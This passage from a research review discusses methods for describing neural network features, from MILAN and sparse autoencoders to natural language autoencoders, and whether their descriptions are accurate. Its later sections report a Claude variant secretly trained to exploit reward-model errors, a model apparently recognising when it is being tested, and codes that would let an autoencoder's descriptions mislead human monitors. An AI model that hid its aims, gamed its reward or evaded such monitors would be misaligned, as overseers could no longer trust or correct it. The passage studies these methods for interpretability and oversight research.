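where λ is 0.2. Subtracting the second term favours descriptions that are specific to the unit. One unit, for example, fired on patches of grass near animals but not on other grass. Suppose 10% of people would write "grass" for its regions and 5% would write it for units in general. For "grass near animals", suppose the figures are 6% and 0.05%. "Grass" is the likelier caption, but "grass near animals" gets the higher score, −1.29 compared with −1.70.

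On four image classifiers, MILAN's descriptions scored 0.31 to 0.38 for similarity to human descriptions, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection's. But MILAN described brass instruments as noodle dishes, and its description of a unit that responded to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes. *CoSy* (2024) points out that MILAN's need for an annotated dataset limits its use on other kinds of task. A more fundamental limit is that MILAN learned to imitate human descriptions, so if people misdescribe a unit because they lack the right concept, a MILAN description that repeats their mistake will score well.

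Researchers name the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) only after training. The search for features therefore doesn't depend on the researchers' vocabulary, although the naming still does.

### Finding concepts that nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this order explains why SAEs have done well on some tasks and badly on others. In detection and steering, someone specifies the concept in advance. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tried 113 detection tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers using SAE latents did no better overall than classifiers using the model's own activations. One likely reason is that a reconstruction can't contain more information than the activation it comes from.

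Other tasks begin without a concept. To find which properties of news headlines attract readers, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on representations of texts, selected the latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model name them. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models or prompting a language model did, and raters found the hypotheses more helpful. Researchers can then label the headlines for a named concept and test whether it predicts engagement, which does not require trusting the SAE.

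Peng and colleagues, however, use "unknown" to mean only that the researcher could not have specified the concept beforehand. Their example is surprise, a familiar concept that might turn out to predict clicks. Their argument supports using SAEs to find words that people hadn't thought of, but not the idea that features go beyond human vocabulary. The check on headlines also works only if someone can describe the latent well enough to label new headlines.

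### The argument for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. Each has concepts the other lacks, and even an apparently shared concept, such as sentiment, probably differs on close inspection. They cite move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts, and AlphaGo may have played it because of a general pattern that people had not recognised.

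The evidence for this premise is mixed. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) studied a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They found many strong correspondences between its representations and human chess concepts, so networks can evidently arrive at human-like concepts without human examples. But searching for known human concepts can't reveal how many other concepts a network has.

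Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also treat understanding and controlling AI as a problem of communication. People need to refer to a machine's concepts and convey their own, which requires words at a useful level of abstraction. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would be too specific to reuse, while "thing" is too general to convey much. Similarly, a full account of a network's computation is too detailed to help anyone, and a record of its inputs and outputs is too coarse to predict what it will do next. A good new word falls between these extremes and names something the learner could grasp with help.

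They add that familiar words encourage confirmation bias. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron" whose activity correlated reasonably well with sentiment on a standard dataset. The name suggests that the neuron responds to what people mean by sentiment. A new name would remind researchers that the neuron's response may differ from the human concept in ways they have not examined.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim conclude from these premises that people should develop new words, or neologisms, both for machine concepts and for human concepts they want to teach to machines. People could combine these words with ordinary language, whereas they can't ask a chatbot for "a latent 4,301 answer, but shorter". One objection is that larger models will share human concepts anyway. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that models with superhuman abilities are likely to widen the gap between human and machine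 concepts.

### Teaching a model a new word

To add a word w to a language model's vocabulary, researchers create a new embedding, the vector that stands for the word, and put the word in prompts such as "Give me a w answer". Each prompt x comes with a preferred response y⁺, which shows the concept, and a rejected response y⁻, which does not. Training changes only the new embedding, so as to minimise

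average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

The loss L falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Every other parameter in the model stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the word.

In an early experiment, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim trained a new word for variety. When they asked the model Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it strongly favoured 5 and 7. After 100 guesses, it had about a 20% chance of having found a randomly chosen number, while uniform guessing gives a 69% chance after ten. With the word in the prompt, the guesses became much more varied. They also trained a word for "good" on responses that Gemma itself had scored highly. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good in this sense, Gemma refused, which fits its tendency to give refusals low scores.

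Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method further on Gemma-3-4B, a small model. They trained one word for each of seven concepts, using 2,100 examples per word. Then they asked the model what each word meant, which they call self-verbalisation. Models can make up answers to such questions, so the researchers put each answer into the prompt in place of the new word and measured its effect:

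share of the gap closed = (score − usual score) / (training score − usual score)

For single-sentence answers, for example, the usual response averaged 42.9 sentences and the training examples averaged 1.2. The table gives the share of this kind of gap closed by the new word, by a long description of it, and by the best one-word synonym.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
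| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions did nearly as well as the words, but Gemma didn't write them alone. It answered a questionnaire about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into a prompt. Gemini may sometimes have picked up a concept from the way Gemma wrote instead of from the definitions Gemma gave, as the researchers suspect happened with "like". A high score also doesn't show that a description means the same as the word. The description for wrong answers called for random strings of characters and misspellings, and the resulting responses scored as even more wrong than the training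 examples.

When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a word trained to produce single-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from a median of 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. When a model explains itself in English, its words may therefore not have their usual meanings.

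The experiment shows that a new word can convey a concept, but all seven concepts have short English names, so it doesn't show that models have concepts people lack. The researchers came closer to showing this when they trained a word for responses to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference response, a property that people can define but would struggle to recognise. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time with the word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. For short responses, examples worked better, at 92% compared with 74% for the word.

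### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025). AlphaZero chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations, so each position has a preferred line of play and rejected ones. Let z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ be the activations t moves into a preferred line and a rejected one. The researchers looked for a direction v, with few non-zero entries, for which v · z⁺ₜ was higher than v · z⁻ₜ at every step. Such a direction represents something the preferred line increases.

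The researchers then kept a candidate concept only if they could find an earlier version of AlphaZero that had not learned it and teach it to that version from examples. They counted a version as not having learned a concept if it agreed with the final version's best move in under 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. To select for novelty, they kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than directions from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

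Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, studied 13 concepts between them. They tried four puzzles for each concept, saw AlphaZero's preferred lines, and then tried new puzzles. The researchers gave them no names or descriptions of the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
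| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Results improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In a position illustrating one concept, White's queen and rook threaten an exposed king. Most players would attack at once, but AlphaZero withdraws the queen to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but say these concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them.

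The study was small, and a solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so the grandmasters may just have learned to look for counterintuitive moves, though Schut and colleagues think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. In an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), they called AlphaZero's knowledge "ultimately not beyond human grasp". But they had kept only concepts they could teach to another network, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

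The study also leaves open whether words would have worked. The grandmasters discussed the plans in ordinary chess language, and many of the concepts combined familiar ideas in positions where people would not normally use them. If other players had studied a careful written explanation instead of the puzzles, their results would have shown how much the examples added.

### Whether a longer phrase would do

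A useful description of a feature has to let people classify new inputs using concepts they already have. A phrase like "whatever activates latent 4,301" can be written for any feature and covers exactly the right inputs, but understanding it doesn't help anyone recognise them.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that it may be possible to describe any concept in existing words, but they object that the description could be long and cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house whenever they mentioned one, and they could not form words like "houseboat". This is a good reason to coin words, but it supports a weaker claim than their title, which says that people can't understand AI with the words they have.

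The results for Gemma also support the weaker claim. Long descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 92% for the new words, so several sentences of English could usually achieve most of the effect of one new word. The worst description was the one for frequent use of "like", a concept that is easy to put into English, so the problem there was Gemma's description rather than a limit of the language.

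Probability under Gemini is a harder case. Anyone can understand the phrase "more probable according to Gemini" and still be unable to tell which of two responses is more probable. People can have an accurate definition without being able to apply it, and they may have to learn how from examples, as the grandmasters apparently did.

### Whether any translation is unique

The philosopher W. V. Quine raised a more general doubt in 1960. He imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", and with suitable adjustments to the rest of the translation, both fit everything the speakers do. Donald Davidson added in 1973 that an interpreter has to work out what speakers believe and what their words mean at the same time, since their behaviour depends on both. Joshi and colleagues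 apply these ideas to networks and conclude that evidence identifies only a class of interpretations, all consistent with the interactions researchers have tried.

If Quine's argument about translation applies to features, no label for a feature is uniquely correct. This is a different problem from having no label, because Quine's linguist has too many translations. New words have the same problem as existing labels, because their training examples also fit several meanings. For example, Gemma's word for single-sentence answers might have meant "brief" or "incomplete", and examples of short answers would not fully distinguish the two meanings.

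Davidson later argued against the idea of a conceptual scheme that could not be translated into ours. His argument counts against the strongest claims about alien concepts, but he was writing about speakers, and there are no statements to translate when the feature is a direction in a chess program.

Researchers can also gather more evidence than Quine's linguist, because they can intervene inside the network. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently when someone brings a magnet near. Likewise, "dog on grass" best described what activated the invented classifier's feature, but switching the feature off gave a reason to prefer "dog". New kinds of experiment can rule out more interpretations, but may still leave more than one.

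### When a familiar word misleads

A familiar word is harmful when people draw untested conclusions from it. Someone who reads the label "dog", for example, will expect the invented feature to fire on dogs indoors, where it usually stays off. With only an index number, they would avoid this mistake but could not predict when the feature fires.

Whether a rough word for a feature is better than none depends on the purpose. For sorting photographs, it is better. But if researchers label a feature "deception" because it activates on some lies, they might treat its inactivity as a sign of honesty. If the feature does not activate on other lies, they would have been safer without the label.

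New words can make an arbitrary unit look like a discovery. TCAV produces a direction even for random pictures, and a researcher could give that direction a name. The lack of a good word may also mean that researchers have picked the wrong unit. Shi and colleagues describe work by Bhalla and colleagues (2026) on how Llama 3.1 8B represents years. The model arranges them along a curve, which SAEs cover with many latents, some selective for a decade and others for a final digit. If one of these latents responds to a stretch of the curve that has no natural name, it may look like a concept that people lack, although the whole curve has an ordinary name, "year". Naming every such fragment would add words without making the model easier to understand.

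## Whether a sentence that identifies an activation also explains it

A paragraph may describe an activation that no single word fits. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe a whole activation in ordinary English instead of labelling one direction at a time. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained them without labels for what any activation meant. A second model reconstructed each activation from its description, and descriptions earned a higher reward when the reconstruction was more accurate. Critics accept that such a description can identify an activation but deny that this makes it an explanation.

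### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser V receives an activation h at the point where a word's embedding would normally enter, and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor R reads only the description and produces an estimate of h. Training scales every activation to length one and minimises

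average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with smaller errors more likely. Researchers then report the share of variance explained:

1 − (average error / average error from always guessing the mean activation)

A value of 0 means that the description is no help, and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

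This loss doesn't favour readable English, or even text related to the activation. When the researchers started from exact copies of the original model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a word. They therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and described what a language model would probably be "thinking about" where each snippet stopped. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries.

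After the warm start alone, the share of variance explained was typically 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty during reinforcement learning kept the verbaliser's writing close to what it had learned in the warm start. In some early runs without a warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish even as the share of variance explained rose.

### The rabbit and the mouse

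Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before Claude wrote the second line, the NLA's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. This suggested Claude had already planned its rhyme.

To test this, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference gave a direction for steering:

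Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

Adding enough of this direction at the line break made Claude stop rhyming with "rabbit" and most often end on "mouse" or "house". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines came out garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

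Adding a direction built from the word "mouse" might just make Claude more likely to mention mice. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude almost always gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation and steered Claude with the difference between the two versions. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit had not introduced the word "odd". But the effect is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour on the public version of the model.

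### Confabulation

The description of the couplet also quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Such invented details are called confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from many descriptions and compare them with the source text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

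Deleting a true claim from a description usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, yet the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The researchers advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes and treating individual claims with suspicion.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that in four NLAs Anthropic had released for open models, between 76% and 93% of claims either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. In NLAs they trained themselves for three models, this share rose as reconstruction improved. Their measure is harsh on claims about the model's own processing, because it would count a correct statement about an unspoken plan as unsupported. Even so, a reader can't assume that any single sentence in these descriptions is true.

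### The case for the method

Despite the confabulations, researchers have used NLAs to make discoveries they would probably not have made by testing a list of concepts. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. On one such prompt, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", the only plausible cue, as if the model had already classified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

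In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool and was relying on that result. An attribution graph, the kind of diagram used in the Dallas and Austin example, supported this account.

The main advantage of NLAs over activation oracles, which are models trained to answer researchers' questions about an activation, is that NLAs don't need a question. It is hard to imagine what question would have uncovered the fixation on Russian. Oracles also learn from questions with known answers, so their training covers only what researchers could check. A question can also prompt a plausible guess. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalisers into oracles, rewording a question shifted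 the scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

NLAs can also help uncover a model's hidden aims. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor investigated a version of Claude that researchers had secretly trained to exploit errors in the model that scored its answers. With an NLA but no access to the training data, the auditor identified the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

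One weakness of this result is that the researchers built the NLA from copies of the model they were investigating. The verbaliser's weights therefore contained traces of the secret training, and its sentences might have drawn on those weights instead of the activation. Li and colleagues (2026) found that this often happens with models of this kind. The verbaliser is also a full language model, so nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence.

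### Enough information is not the same as a true description

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests only whether a description contains enough information to recover the activation, not whether the description is true. They imagine an NLA describing a state as one that fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state, and the second characterises it by describing what it does.

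If the reconstructor can already recover the activation from "sorry" and "unfortunately", deleting the clause that characterises the activation does not lower the score. Replacing that clause with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as far as the new words move the reconstructed vector, so a false clause that moves the vector to the right place scores as well as a true one. Intervening on the activation could distinguish the two clauses, because they imply different changes in what the model writes.

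Šekrst and Geld say that even the rabbit experiment does not justify using reconstruction as a criterion for explanation. Editing the description moved the reconstruction to a different activation, which shows that "rabbit" helped to pick out a state. But the researchers learned what that state does from an intervention, in which they steered Claude and read its poem. The answer "Sacramento" in the Dallas experiment also came from an intervention.

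By this argument, a good score does not guarantee a true description, but a true description can still earn a reward. Suppose "sorry" and "unfortunately" also activate the model when it is only quoting someone's apology. If the activations in the two situations differ, stating which situation it is would help the reconstructor. The reward depends on how much of the activation changes, so a fact that greatly affects the output but barely changes the vector would earn almost nothing.

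The problem is most serious where there is no independent check. NLA descriptions suggested that Claude knew it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower such figures, as expected if the descriptions tracked a belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial wording or benchmark formatting would change the same way. These results show that something in Claude distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not that it is a belief about being tested.

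### Two autoencoders with the same score

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a related point. Take any trained NLA and choose a rule σ that exchanges texts one for one, so that it can be undone. For example, σ might swap "trademark" and "copyright" wherever they occur. Apply σ to everything the verbaliser writes, and undo it just before the reconstructor reads the text. The reconstructor then receives exactly the words it received before:

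R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

Every reconstruction stays the same, and so does every score based on it. But a person who reads the descriptions will now think that a conversation about trademarks is about copyright. Since an accurate NLA and a misleading one can have identical scores, even a perfect reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that people can rely on the descriptions.

The proof concerns NLAs that could exist, and the warm start makes such a swap unlikely in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the descriptions, or translating them into French, only slightly lowered the share of variance explained, so their NLAs don't seem to depend on a code hidden in the wording. But something similar can happen, as an experiment cited by Denamganaï shows. Zhang and Turner (2026) gave an NLA a warm start on implausible descriptions. It explained 0.68 of the variance,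 compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

### True accounts and close rivals

Denamganaï then tested whether the descriptions help a reader tell true accounts of a conversation from false ones, using the released NLAs for two open models. The test covered 96 real conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. A language model wrote short true accounts of each conversation and, for each account, up to eight false rivals that changed one or two claims. For example, if the user asked about trademark compliance, a rival might substitute copyright. The rivals have the same role as matched negatives in tests of labels.

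A judge model read the NLA's description of one activation near the end of the conversation and had to pick the true account. Its score is the share of rivals that it ranked below the true account. Some rivals sound wrong even without evidence, so Denamganaï repeated the test with descriptions from other conversations to find the score that required no relevant information. The gain is

(score − score with the wrong description) / (1 − score with the wrong description)

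For Qwen, the judge scored 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with the wrong one, a gain of 12%. In the table, "reworded" means that a paraphrase replaced the true account, so that it could not be identified by phrasing it shared with the rival accounts.

| What the judge read | Gain, original wording | Gain, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| NLA description, Qwen | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| NLA description, Gemma | 26% | 25% |
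| Transcript, Qwen's conversations | 99.7% | 91.8% |

Identifying the conversation was much easier. When the false options were accounts of other conversations, monitors that read Qwen's descriptions or activations gained 58% to 74%, apart from one small model that failed at both tasks. The descriptions therefore usually showed which conversation they came from, but seldom showed which of several similar statements about it was true.

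A private code between a verbaliser and its reconstructor doesn't explain the failure. Denamganaï also used the reconstructors as monitors, by comparing the vector for each account with the vector for the description. On Qwen's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor separated true accounts from rivals as well as Qwen's own did, although it had never trained with Qwen's verbaliser. Other methods did no better. For Gemma, the judge gained 19% when it read an activation oracle's answer instead, though the oracle's only prompt was "Describe this text."

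But the descriptions may account for only part of the loss. A single activation need not contain every detail of a long conversation, and a linear probe on Qwen's activations gained only 17%, or 5% when the true account was reworded. If the activation doesn't record whether the user said "trademark" or "copyright", a faithful description of it can't show which word was used.

### Whether a hint caused the answer

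Denamganaï's other experiment avoids this difficulty by asking about something the activation does contain. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is D. If Qwen answered B without the hint and D with it, the hint caused the answer. In control prompts, the hint pointed to the answer Qwen also gave without it. A monitor had to distinguish these two cases. The transcript alone isn't enough to do this, because Qwen gives the hinted answer in both.

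Monitors could also inflate their scores by always predicting that a hint to a wrong answer had an effect. Denamganaï therefore scored the monitors separately on questions where every hint was wrong.

A linear probe on the activation just before the answer could partly separate cases where the hint mattered from controls. It ranked a case where the hint mattered above a control with probability 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. Yet none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. Monitors that read these descriptions gained at most 8%. On Qwen's questions with wrong hints, a judge gained 17% from reading the transcript, presumably by guessing when a model would follow a hint.

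This is the strongest evidence for Šekrst and Geld's distinction. The activation contained information about why the model gave its answer, but the descriptions covered the question and its topic instead, probably because the topic accounts for much more of the activation's variance than the hint's influence does.

Denamganaï read the activations at only one position, so descriptions of other tokens might have mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also tested whether NLAs can reveal that a hint misled a model. They modified NLAs to read several layers and positions at once and to make fewer false claims, which improved results on their tests. They found that scores on every test rose early in training but further training could lower some of them, so better reconstruction did not always make an NLA more useful.

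### Two attempted repairs

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and a description correctly narrows this to right or left. The description is informative, but the two remaining directions average to zero, so the reconstructor still has no good single guess. Its expected squared error is 2 with or without the description, so the verbaliser gets no reward for writing it.

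Flow-NLA also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, from which it must remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between "right" and "up", a description that rules out "up" becomes useful. The table shows the share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.

| Model | Standard training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
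| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

A judge could answer questions about the source text with similar accuracy from either kind of description. Flow-NLA therefore reduced confabulation without losing much information, but most claims were still unsupported. The new reward still depends on recovering the activation, so a false clause can still raise it if the clause helps with that recovery.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changes the model under study instead. Dingeto first replaced 1,517 specific claims in descriptions of Qwen's activations with false alternatives, one at a time. Only about 2% of the replacements made the reconstruction clearly worse. This is a lower bound on how many of the claims the reconstructor uses, because the test often misses information that it does use. In artificial stories with known facts, verbalisers and reconstructors also developed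 private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording.

Dingeto's remedy, called decodability supervision, adds small linear predictors while the model itself is training:

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × predictors' loss

The predictors must read chosen facts from one layer, so the model learns to keep those facts in a form that a linear probe can find. The number w sets how much weight this requirement gets. In the artificial stories, new NLAs then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On the pretrained model Pythia-160M, they did so only 44% to 46% of the time, up from almost never without the remedy. But an independent probe could check their claims, ranking a true claim above a false one with a probability of 0.96, up from 0.82.

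Decodability supervision lacks much of what made NLAs attractive. Someone has to choose the facts in advance, so the method would not have revealed the fixation on Russian. It also requires retraining the model, so its results describe the retrained model, not the original.

### Using the text as a label for one direction

A whole activation combines many features, but most disputes about explanation concern single features. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) gave an NLA single directions to describe. They compared the NLA with their own method, MAEM, a language model that writes example texts meant to activate a given direction as strongly as possible. Anyone can check an example by running the original model on it.

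The directions were steering vectors for known concepts and behaviours. The J-lens lists tokens associated with a direction, and corpus search finds passages that activate it strongly. A judge read eight texts from each method and chose the right concept from ten.

| Method | 334 text concepts | 119 behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| MAEM | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| NLA | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| J-lens | 85.3% | 71.4% |
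| Corpus search | 61.4% | 51.3% |

The NLA did about as well as MAEM, and much better than the top-activating passages that researchers usually use to write labels. On SAE latents, however, labels based on corpus passages predicted new activations better than labels based on either method's text. Unless the nine wrong options are close rivals of the right one, choosing among ten concepts is a test of identification. It shows that the NLA can find a good name for a direction, but not that a longer account of what the direction does would be true.

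### A test that an explanation would have to pass

Šekrst and Geld recommend that researchers report identifying clauses separately from characterising ones. To check a characterising clause, they suggest editing it and seeing whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the clause. If it does, researchers would steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare its behaviour with what the clause predicts.

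This check would be a clear improvement, but a direction made from an edited sentence encodes the edit, so Claude might respond to "even numbers are penalised" as it would to a new instruction, even if the original sentence described its state incorrectly. The test therefore also needs interventions that don't come from the reconstructor, and rival explanations that predict different results.

In the rigged calculator example, one explanation is that Claude copied an answer it had stored before the tool ran. Another is that Claude saw the tool's result and then worked out the sum again. To test between them, researchers could replace the stored answer with one from a different sum, leaving the question and the tool's result unchanged. Claude's reply should change if the first explanation is right and still be 491 if the second is.

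A judge would predict the outcome from the NLA's description alone. This would be repeated over many cases, chosen before anyone had read the descriptions. The judge would have to do better than a judge given a description from another case, and better than a judge given only the transcript. Otherwise the description might just repeat what anyone could guess from the transcript.

Researchers could examine Claude's supposed belief that it is being tested by using real requests that look like exam questions and tests that read like ordinary messages. If the descriptions mentioned testing only for the real requests, that would suggest that the state tracks formatting. But a disguised test might also fool Claude, and then a state that represented its belief would give the same result. To distinguish formatting from belief, researchers would need to use exam-like prompts that Claude has good reason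 to think are real requests, and check whether the descriptions stop mentioning a test.
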